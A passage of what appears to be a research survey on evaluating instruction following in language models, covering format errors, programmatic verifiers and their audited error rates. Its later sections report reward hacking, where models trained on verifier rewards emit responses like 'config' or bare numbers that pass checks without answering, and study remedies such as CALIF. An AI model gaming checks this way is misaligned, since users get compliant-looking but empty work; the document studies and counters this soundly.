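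A model that obeys one simple instruction can still fail to meet several constraints at once. The same 27-billion-parameter model met every constraint in only 51.4% of Shen and colleagues' prompts, averaged over five sciences, and a 122-billion-parameter version did no better, at 50.4%. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, reached 65.7%, but it met only 51.3% of constraints on letters, such as writing everything in capitals, so a far newer model still struggled with instructions much like those in KCIF. Shen and colleagues did not test the stronger models that have appeared since.

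### Answers that the scorer cannot read

A constraint can affect accuracy even when nobody means to test it, because most benchmarks ask for answers in a form that a program can read. Lim and Lim (2026), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, isolated this effect by changing only the labels on multiple-choice options. They told 20 models to respond with the label alone and scored the responses by exact match, without first extracting the answer. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

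On the harder MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.4% when the answer labels were numbers and 8.4% when they were letters. The questions and options were the same, so a gap of about 30 points can hardly reflect a difference in knowledge. The model gave a permitted label in 99.8% of responses with numbers, but in only 15.0% with letters. Accepting digits as well as letters raises the 15.0% to 91.0%, so the model had usually written a digit where the prompt asked for a letter.

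In a further test, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. No model can know the answer to such a question, but a model that always picks one of the four labels should score about 25%. Models averaged 23.3% when the labels were numbers and 13.9% when they were letters. This test comes close to measuring obedience without knowledge, but it gives no credit to a model that points out that the options are blank, which many users would consider a sensible reply. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, and Lim and Lim ran them in a compressed form that may have made them less reliable.

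Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, use a simple measure of the problem, the response error rate (RER). It is the share of responses that begin with no valid option, right or wrong:

$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{\text{responses that begin with no valid option}}{\text{all responses}}$$

They tested ten open models on the same questions in English and Bengali. Their main score, which they call exact match, is really a prefix match, so every response counts as right, wrong or unreadable. If we divide the score by the readable share, $1 - \mathrm{RER}$, we get the accuracy among readable responses. An LLM judge that ignored format provides a separate estimate of how often the answer was right. For four cases, in per cent:

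| Model and language | Score | RER | Right among readable | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, English | 88.5 | 0.7 | 89.1 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, English | 45.8 | 49.4 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| Mistral 7B, English | 17.0 | 73.3 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Bengali | 59.9 | 24.7 | 79.5 | 76.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 70B had the second-lowest English score of the ten models but the highest score from the judge. It tends to write out its reasoning before answering, so about half of its responses did not begin with an option.

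Format errors can also distort comparisons between languages. Qwen2.5 72B scored 29.5 points lower in Bengali than in English, but only 8.9 points lower when the judge scored it. The gaps differ because almost all of the model's unreadable responses were in Bengali. The judge also makes mistakes. On one English dataset, it scored seven models far below their string-match scores, although most of them had almost no format errors. The last two columns of the table agree closely, which is reassuring because only one of them depends on the judge.

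Estimating a model's knowledge from its accuracy on readable responses assumes that the unreadable ones would have been right just as often. Without that assumption, the response error rate (RER) still limits the estimate. The lower limit is the model's score, which treats every unreadable answer as wrong, and the upper limit is that score plus the RER, which treats every one as right. For DeepSeek-R1 70B in English, the range is 45.8% to 95.2%.

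### Whether an unreadable answer is a wrong answer

Researchers disagree about how to score responses from which the final answer can't be extracted. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) gives a clear example from BenchHub, the collection of 54 benchmarks in ten languages that it introduced. BenchHub's prompts ask models to use a standard formatting command to put the final answer in a box. For the small model Gemma-3-4B, extraction failed on 97.99% of Korean responses and 13.33% of English ones. If all the failures count as wrong, the model's Korean score cannot exceed 2.01%, however much it knows.

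The researchers counted them as wrong, arguing that the prompts gave the same instruction in both languages, so the failures partly reflect how well the model follows instructions in Korean. Lim and Lim defend strict scoring on practical grounds. If a law firm's software sorts documents by one of three fixed labels, a response outside those labels can break the process even when its reasoning is sound.

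Bhowmik and colleagues argue that a single exact-match score cannot serve as a measure of ability when format errors are common, and that benchmarks should report the rate of those errors beside it. Murthy and colleagues decided whether to penalise a format error based on the purpose of the instruction. They asked models to write "Response:" before the final answer but did not penalise a missing marker, because it was only there for the scoring program. They did penalise a model that printed the answer's label when instructed to print its text.

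The BenchHub researchers later improved their Korean extraction program and rescored everything, and the results partly support both sides. Gemma's failure rate fell from 97.99% to 1.14%. Nearly all of its responses had contained an answer, so the original figure mostly reflected whether the model boxed its answers and showed very little about what it knew in Korean. However, when the researchers read 160 of the responses that still failed, they found a valid answer in only two. The others repeated the options, went off topic or gave no answer, and it is hard to see why they would deserve credit.

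The rankings barely changed. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.99, which for 15 models allows little more than one model moving two places. This is somewhat reassuring for a reader who wants to know which model is best, but it doesn't help one who wants to know how well Gemma-3-4B answers questions in Korean.

Scoring the answer and the constraint separately resolves much of the dispute. A correct answer outside the required box is then scored as correct but as breaking the constraint, and a response with no answer is scored as wrong.

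## Programs that check each constraint

In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues released IFEval, a benchmark that scores constraints without any reference answers. Each constraint in a prompt has its own short program, and a model's score depends only on what those programs return. The researchers wanted to avoid the cost and inconsistency of human ratings, and they didn't want scores to depend on another language model's ability.

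IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. The constraints belong to 25 types in nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | exactly N bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | use a given word N times |
| Length | 4 | at most N words |
| Letter case | 3 | no capital letters |
| Required elements | 2 | a postscript at the end |
| Start and end | 2 | finish with an exact phrase |
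| Combination | 2 | repeat the request, then answer it |
| Language | 1 | respond only in a given language |
| Punctuation | 1 | no commas |

The researchers wrote the prompts by attaching randomly chosen constraints to simple requests. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The varied wording makes it harder for a model to score well just by recognising a stock phrase.

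A verifier receives the response and the settings of the constraint, such as a word limit. For "Answer with at most N words", it could look like this:

```
function at_most_words(response, limit):
    words = split response at spaces and line breaks
    if number of words <= limit:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Even this program requires a decision about what counts as a word. It counts "state-of-the-art" as one word, whereas a program that also splits at hyphens would count four. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by stating the counting rule in the prompt. A word-count program also doesn't check whether the response is correct. One IFEval prompt asks for an answer of fewer than 487 words on who built the first artificial ice rink, and a short response with the wrong name would pass.

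### Strict and loose scoring

The strict score is computed by running the verifier on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that this rejects some responses that most people would accept. For example, an email might be required to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". Models often bold words with asterisks, and a program that looks for the exact phrase will not find it if asterisks interrupt it.

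The loose score allows for such habits. It uses three edits: removing asterisks and similar marks, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. Applying or skipping each edit gives $2^3 = 8$ versions of the response, including the original, and the response passes if any version passes:

$$\text{loose}(y, c) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} v_c\big(T_t(y)\big)$$

Here $v_c$ is the verifier for constraint $c$, and $T_1, \dots, T_8$ produce the eight versions of response $y$. Deleting the first line keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, and deleting the last line does the same for a closing such as "Hope it helps."

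Loose scoring can also pass a response that broke a constraint. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia in two lines, "Sure, here it is:" and "the capital of australia is canberra". The whole response has ten words, and the second line has six.

| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| All in lower case | broken | met |
| At most eight words | broken | met |
| At least ten words | met | met |

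The loose verdicts may suit a person who skips the opening line, but if the response goes straight into a space with room for eight words, the strict verdict on length is right. Loose scoring also allows a different version of the response for each constraint, so a prompt can count as fully passed even though no single version meets every constraint. For example, if the prompt asks for at least ten words, all in lower case, the full response meets the first constraint and the second line alone meets the other.

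Loose scoring only modestly raised the scores of the first models that Zhou and colleagues tested. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, rose from 43.1% to 47.0%. Zhou and colleagues report both scores and treat the loose one as a supplement.

### New constraints in IFBench

IFEval's constraint types are public, so developers can train models on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the technical report for the model Nemotron-4 340B describes generating training data from these constraint types. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

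Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models' skill at following constraints carries over to unfamiliar ones. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as writing every Nth word in French or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The researchers took the requests from real chatbot conversations that they had not released publicly, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. IFBench uses the same strict and loose scoring as IFEval. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

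The researchers attribute the gap between the two benchmarks to overfitting, meaning that models had learned IFEval's constraints rather than the general skill. Lower scores on IFBench don't prove this, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints for it. One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained a model on constraints with one range of numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on the same constraints with another range, such as 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training had covered the tested range, which suggests it had partly learned particular values.

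Training an 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval's constraints and 29 new types raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%. Its score on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%.

### Constraints that a program can't check

Many common constraints have no verifier. Zhou and colleagues give the example "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear. Vasileva rejected three candidate constraints because no simple program could check them: a formal tone throughout, a new argument in each paragraph, and factual accuracy. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, wrote 24 constraints but left two out of their experiments because checking them required an LLM judge. One called for exactly one analogy and the other for a counterargument.

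Relevance is difficult to check for the same reason. A program can check that a response mentions a keyword, but not that the sentence around it helps to answer the question. Conditional content adds another step. To check "If the symptoms could be dangerous, tell the reader to call a doctor", a program would first have to work out whether the symptoms could be dangerous. It could more easily check "If the response is longer than 200 words, add a summary line", because it would only have to count the words and find the line.

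A user may also want a constraint to apply to only part of a response, such as one section in German or a word used three times in the introduction. Goldstein and colleagues classify the constraints in IFEval and IFBench as applying to the whole response. IFEval comes closest to checking a specific part with a constraint on the first word of a particular paragraph. This gap is easier to close than the others because a program can check part of a response if it can find where that part begins and ends.

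A benchmark that uses only programs can test only what a program can check, which is a selective sample of what users ask for. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints are hard to check and that some of the constraints they test may seem contrived. A high score on IFEval shows that a model can count, format text and include required words, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can keep to a tone or write for a particular audience.

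### Small changes to the prompt

Even for constraints that programs check well, a score on one fixed set of prompts may not carry over to slightly different ones. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tested this with word limits in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They took 48 IFEval prompts and varied the requested length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. A ten-word change, such as from "at most 600" to "at most 610", could make the model Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed.

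They then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of the 541 prompts. One of these prompts asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well. Its variants, like those of every other prompt, are of three kinds, with three of each:

- a rephrasing, which asks for the same thing in other words
- a distractor, which adds a compatible constraint, such as plain text with blank lines between paragraphs, that the program does not score
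- a reconfiguration, which changes a setting, such as "around 450 words", or the task

One language model wrote the variants, and another checked them against the verifiers' code. The second model also flagged some of IFEval's original prompts. Many of these were flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them before testing any models.

The measure, reliable@k, gives credit only if the model passes all $k$ prompts in a group. For a group of prompts with responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$,

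$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{pass}(y_j) = k\Big]$$

where $\text{pass}(y_j)$ is 1 if the response meets every scored constraint and 0 otherwise. The reported figure is the average over all 541 groups. With $k = 1$, only the original prompt counts, and the measure is the ordinary prompt-level score. These are the results for the most and least reliable of the 46 models, in per cent:

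| Prompts that the model must pass | GPT-5 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9 | 58.0 |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4 | 41.4 |
| Original and three with distractors | 86.5 | 33.3 |
| Original and three reconfigurations | 88.7 | 34.2 |
| All ten | 78.4 | 22.2 |

Qwen3-0.6B has the largest drop in the experiment, from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%. GPT-5's relative drop is 18.3%. The lower score requires a model to pass all ten prompts in a group, which is harder than passing one, so Qwen3-0.6B's result doesn't mean that rewording a prompt makes a model 61.8% less accurate. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only $0.959^{10}$, or about 66%, of the time. It actually scored 78.4%, so its failures must cluster on certain groups of prompts.

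The results still show real inconsistency. Dong and colleagues removed deliberate randomness by making the models choose the most probable next word at each step, so most of the variation should come from the prompts themselves. The rankings also changed, with Gemma-3-27B placing 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th when all ten had to pass. A developer who chose a model by its IFEval score could easily miss one that handles small variations better.

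### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier's verdicts are repeatable, but they can still be wrong. Vasileva described a particularly detailed audit in August 2026. The benchmark under audit puts up to 12 constraints in one prompt and checks them all with programs. For an early version with 30 constraint types, Vasileva examined 55,962 failed checks and found 5,733 wrong verdicts, or 10.2%. Most of them had one of four causes:

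- In 3,721 cases, the model added a comment that broke the constraint, such as "Note: I wrote this without using the letter 'j' anywhere".
- In 892 cases, the program read formatting marks as text. If a model put the first letter of a sentence in bold, the program took an asterisk to be the first character.
- In 503 cases, blocks of computer code in the response distorted counts of sentences, lines or words.
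- In 379 cases, the program treated the full stop after a list number as the end of a sentence.

The verdicts with the first cause are arguably correct, because the prompt banned the letter from the entire response, with no exceptions, and the user would receive the note along with everything else. If we count them as correct, the error rate falls to 3.6%. More rarely, the verifier rejected valid solutions to logic puzzles, as exact match would. More than half of the puzzles had several valid solutions, but the verifier accepted only the one stored in the benchmark.

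Models had to put their final text between a pair of answer tags so that their notes would not be scored. Some models quoted the instruction about the tags before answering, and the scoring program read the first pair of tags instead of the last. The error affected more than 7,581 scored rows, which is about 2% of the 369,753 checks in the expanded benchmark if each row holds one check. Another program misread responses that contained more than one JSON object and wrongly rejected 1,051 puzzle solutions. Correcting that program alone would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on the puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed both programs and rescored the responses, but left some known faults in a program that reads ordered lists.

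After a pilot audit, Anand and Chattaraj, who studied how compliance falls as constraints accumulate, decided to accept harmless differences in markup, such as any style of bullet point, and changed 8.0% of their programs' verdicts. In a later audit, people labelled about 500 responses without seeing the programs' verdicts. Of the 19 programs audited, 18 agreed with the human labels every time. The other, which checked for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of fifteen responses. The audit also exposed a bug in the program that checked title length, which the researchers fixed before calculating these figures.

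Full agreement is limited evidence that a given verifier is accurate, because each was tested on only 15 to 31 responses. A program that is wrong 10% of the time would make no errors on 15 responses about one time in five. Across all the verifiers, though, there were only three errors in about 500 labels, which suggests that an audited set of simple verifiers can be highly accurate.

Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, found a low error rate in a different setting, where AI agents carry out tasks in simulated services such as email and messaging. Their programs, which they call assertion code, check the state of the services afterwards, for example whether the agent sent one reply in the right thread. They compared the programs' verdicts with those of an LLM judge and had a language model review a sample of the disagreements. They estimated that the assertion code had wrongly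 rejected 2.1% of attempts before they corrected it. This method cannot detect errors that the program and the judge share.

Most of the errors in these audits are false rejections, partly because researchers examined failures most closely. Vasileva examined responses that had passed and found empty code blocks in 82.4% of the passes on one constraint, which asked for a set number of code blocks.

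### Whether the errors outweigh the benefits

Programs are still the best way to check constraints that a simple rule can express, provided that someone audits the programs. They make large tests affordable because a check such as a word count costs practically nothing. IFEval++ required 5,410 responses from each of 46 models, or almost 250,000 in total. Judging them all with an LLM would have cost about $19,000 at the rate that Qin and colleagues paid for GPT-4's judgments, though LLM judges have probably become cheaper since.

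Programs are also easier to correct than people or LLM judges. Anyone can read the code, fix the faulty line and rerun the program on stored responses. After fixing the title bug, Anand and Chattaraj rescored everything without requesting new responses from a model.

Repeatability means that a faulty verifier makes the same mistake on every similar response, so adding prompts does not average out the error. The error can also affect some models much more than others. In the early version of Vasileva's benchmark, notes alone caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures to avoid a forbidden letter. Such errors matter most when comparing the strongest models. GPT-5 failed only about 22 of IFEval's 541 prompts, so a few wrong verdicts could change its rank relative to a close competitor.

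### Verifiers written by language models

Language models could save the time it takes to write a verifier by hand for every new constraint, but the automatically generated checks in Peng and colleagues' pilot experiment were unreliable even on hard constraints. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can write verifiers, using 19 models and 222 tasks for AI agents, such as calling software tools, changing customer records and repairing code. A model received the task and its environment and had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The researchers then ran each program on hidden solutions, which totaled 4,993 across all tasks, 1,566 of them valid.

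Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Across models, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers had the best overall result in the main comparison, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. On average, verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions for tool calls, 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for tasks that changed stored data.

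Much of the verifiers' apparent strictness did not help separate good solutions from bad ones. In the detailed records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. One verifier for a banking task had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless query for a customer's dispute history. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them all. Another checked for office products by keyword, but its list omitted headphones.

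The models could test their verifiers before submitting them, but these tests often missed faults. Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers with unjustified checks. For eight of them, the model had tried only solutions that its own check allowed, and for the other eight, it had never confirmed that any correct solution passed. More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score. The researchers suggest testing a verifier on solutions that differ in ways the task permits, but they have not measured how much this would help.

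These tasks are much harder to check than a word limit, so the acceptance rates probably understate how well models can write verifiers for simple constraints. Established benchmarks have similar problems. Before the experiment, Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their 267 candidate tasks because the original benchmarks' checks or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of those tasks, the checking program had counted skipped tests as passes.

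## Responses that satisfy the constraints without answering the request

A verifier can correctly pass a response that doesn't adequately answer the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from IFBench in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer a request and include exactly five numbers. The model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three LLM judges gave this response an average of 2.00 out of 10 as an answer to the request. Without the constraint, the same model wrote a full explanation that scored 9.33. The verifier worked as designed, because it counts numbers and the response contains five.

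### Frontier models on IFBench

Yoon and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and response quality in frontier models. Constraint satisfaction is IFBench's prompt-level loose score. Response quality is a mark from 1 to 10 for how well the response answers the request, averaged over three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. All the models answered well when given the request alone, and adding the constraint lowered quality most for those that satisfied constraints best. Artificial Analysis, a widely used service that ranks models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores, so its ranking would not show this loss of quality.

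The scoring method itself produces part of this pattern. The judges marked each response against the request without its constraint, and a few of IFBench's constraints rule out answering the request. One tells the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and "do not answer the actual request!" Another tells it to output one given sentence and ignore everything else. A model that obeys must get a low mark for quality, even though it could have got a high one by disobeying and answering. Other constraints allow an answer but make a good one hard to write, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint, but the copying constraints are still in their published list. The judges' prompt also asks for depth and "sufficient detail", which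 penalises short responses even when the constraint requires them.

The trend across frontier models is therefore weak evidence that the highest-scoring models fail to answer the request. The DeepSeek example is stronger evidence of such a failure, since a full explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers.

Constraints can hurt performance even when they leave plenty of room for a good answer. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measuring whether answers were correct instead of asking judges to mark them. They took problems in mathematics, code and multi-step question answering that a model had already solved. For each problem, they turned features of the model's successful response, such as its length, method or keywords, into five constraints, then gave the model the problem again with those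 constraints added. The earlier response had already met the constraints and solved the problem, so the model was capable of doing both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its problems again, and GPT-4.1 mini 76.3%. In a further test on mathematics, eight models had to include up to 16 keywords. On average they met over 94% of these constraints but solved only 84% of the problems.

Some of that loss has nothing to do with constraints. When Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to make them equally long, without adding constraints, six models failed 2.1% to 7.4% of the problems they had solved before. With the constraints, the same models failed 8.7% to 13.5%. The constraints therefore do lower accuracy, but by less than the headline figures. Some of the failures were also slips, such as a missing unit after a correct solution.

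### When the verifier becomes the reward

Developers also use verifiers for training, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a common version, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a program scores each one. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) writes the quantity that training maximises as

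$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. This is simply the probability that the verifier accepts a response. If a thoughtful explanation and "No. 0 1 2 3 4," both pass, they earn the same reward. A short response may even pass more often. For example, a text of five words has little chance of breaking a rule against repeating words, and training would then favour it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

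Pyatkin and colleagues reported this problem in 2025, when they released IFBench. The training that raised their 8-billion-parameter model's IFBench score lowered its score from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares responses to ordinary requests. When GPT-4.1 scored how well responses answered the request, the model did better before the training than after it. In one example, the prompt posed a problem about the best price for potted flowers and required a response of at least 972 words that included certain keywords. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

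Yoon and colleagues repeated this kind of training under matched conditions. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and five model settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. The reward was the share of constraints that the response met. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, and it fell in all five settings.

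Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. Constraints that leave no room for an answer can't explain that drop, because the earlier responses met the same constraints and were rated higher on average. Such constraints could explain some of the overall fall, because a model that obeys more of them will lose marks. On prompts where the model met the constraints only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points.

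One of these prompts asks what a piece of code does and forbids using any word more than five times. Before training, the model explained the code in three sentences, passed and scored 7 for quality. After training, it responded only with the word "config", which also passed but scored 1 for quality. Another prompt asks for definitions of four musical terms in a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four terms with the right separator but didn't define any of them.

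### The OLMo 3 models

These experiments used small models trained only on constraints, whereas developers usually mix several kinds of task. OLMo 3 is a useful test because its developers publish the model at each stage of training. They apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the better of two responses, before RLVR. Yoon and colleagues compared three DPO models with their RLVR successors. In all three pairs, the RLVR model satisfied more constraints on IFBench but gave lower-quality responses.

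The developers' own results are more mixed. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training on IFEval's constraints alone traded AlpacaEval scores for IFEval scores. They therefore mixed in mathematics, code and general chat, with an LLM judge scoring the chat responses, and report that the mixture prevented this trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores of the released models before and after the RLVR stage were:

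| Model | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| 32B Think (3.0) | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| 32B Think (3.1, longer training) | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
| 7B Instruct | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| 32B Instruct | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

The small changes in the 7B models' AlpacaEval scores may be mostly noise, since scores on this test typically vary by about 1.2 points from run to run. The 32B models show a clearer loss, but the constraint reward is unlikely to be the only cause, because the Instruct model lost the most on AlpacaEval, 9.9 points, and gained only 3.4 on IFBench. The Think model's longer run fits the reward-hacking account better. Between training steps 750 and 2,300, its IFBench score rose by 20.5 points and its AlpacaEval score fell by 5.1, while most scores outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following barely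 changed.

### The term that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what a verifier reward misses. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. By this rule, the logarithm of a response's probability, given both the request and the constraints, is

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every response, so the best response is the one with the highest sum of the first two.

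The first term is high if the response meets the constraints, and the verifier reward stands in for it. The second is high if the response is a likely reply to the request alone, and nothing in the verifier reward corresponds to it. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to a request to explain some code, but it gets the same reward as a full explanation.

A model can estimate the missing term, because it assigns a probability to each token of a text. Yoon and colleagues take the average log-probability over the response's tokens:

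$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, responses to IFBench prompts averaged −1.50 before training, a typical probability of about 22% per token, and −5.91, or about 0.3%, after training on the verifier reward. The likelihood of OLMo 3's responses also fell after RLVR. Likelihood is only a rough guide to quality, because a fluent mistake can be very likely and an original answer can be unlikely.

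### Why rewarding likelihood produced repetition

Yoon and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a bonus that grows with likelihood, but quality fell even further than under the verifier reward alone. After a phrase has appeared a few times, the model assigns the next repetition a high probability, so repeating it raises the average log-probability without adding anything to the answer. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

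Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The researchers then calculate how likely each of them is as a reply to the request alone. The constrained response sets the lower bound, $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained response sets the upper bound, $\ell_1$. With $r_{\text{ver}}$ as the share of constraints met, a new response with likelihood $\ell$ earns

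$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}} > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. A response like "config" falls below the lower bound and gets no bonus, though it keeps its verifier reward. A repetitive response rises above the upper bound and earns nothing. If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, no response gets a bonus, but the upper bound still applies. Removing either bound shows what it does. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning:

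| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

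Over all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and left response quality about where it started, at 4.59. The increase in constraint satisfaction was only 43% of the gain from the verifier reward alone. Some of the missing gain would presumably have come from responses like "config", and is not worth having. The rest may reflect a drawback of the method, because the upper bound can also prevent a good response from being rewarded if it is more predictable than the model's own earlier one.

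A simpler remedy is to penalise the model more heavily for drifting from its earlier behaviour. For Qwen3-1.7B, this worked less well than CALIF, because a penalty strong enough to restore quality to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, less than a point above its starting value.

### How far to trust the quality scores

Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings, and the quality scores in the training experiments come from a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same judge also compared responses from CALIF with responses from verifier-only training, reading each pair in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied 213. This result agrees with the quality scores but isn't independent of them. CALIF's responses were also longer, which may have inflated its lead if the judge favors detail. But ranking a three-sentence explanation above "config" doesn't require subtle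 judgment, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

CALIF also improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons across three other benchmarks, whose rubrics cover both the request and the constraints, while verifier-only training did so in 14. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one scoring prompt.

Training on verifiers does not always make answers worse. *SciIF* (2026), which covers scientific problems, reports that such training raised the share of constraints met from 5.0% to 11.7%, while the share of correct answers rose from 24.3% to 25.7%. The training included a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, and the gain in constraints was modest, so the training may have been too weak to make the model neglect the problems.

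### Adding a check on the answer

Another remedy is to score the answer during training. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, trained to predict human preferences. A response that met the constraints gained a point if its preference score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, close to its original 33.5, but IFBench rose from 25.5% to only 30%, compared with 44.6% without the reward model, so most of the improvement in following constraints was lost.

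*IFDECORATOR* uses an LLM judge to check whether the response fulfils the intent of the instruction, and gives no reward if it doesn't. To measure reward hacking separately, the researchers wrote trap instructions that invite shortcuts, such as a request for a blog title in double angle brackets. A model that returns "<<title>>" has copied the placeholder instead of writing a title. The intent check reduced the share of trap instructions on which the model took the shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%.

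Training on a judge's scores can teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) found that models trained only on constraints that programs can check consistently outperformed models trained on a mixture that also included judged constraints, because the judge missed many bad responses and the models learned to exploit this. More detailed criteria may not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that even strong judges using rubrics can favour responses that judges without rubrics rate worse overall.

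Yoon and colleagues also tried a judge reward, giving a bonus to responses that Qwen3-30B-A3B scored above its average. On Tülu 3 8B, this produced slightly higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 against 29.78). The quality comparison is biased toward the judge reward, because the training judge used the same scoring prompt as the final evaluation.

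If a program can check the answer to a request, a benchmark does not need a quality judge. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) tests models on MathIF, a set of mathematics problems with added constraints. Its main score is the share of responses that solve the problem and meet every constraint, so a response that meets the constraints without solving the problem earns no credit. Open-ended requests have no such answer, so their scores still depend on people or LLM judges.

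## GPT-4 and later models as judges of whole responses

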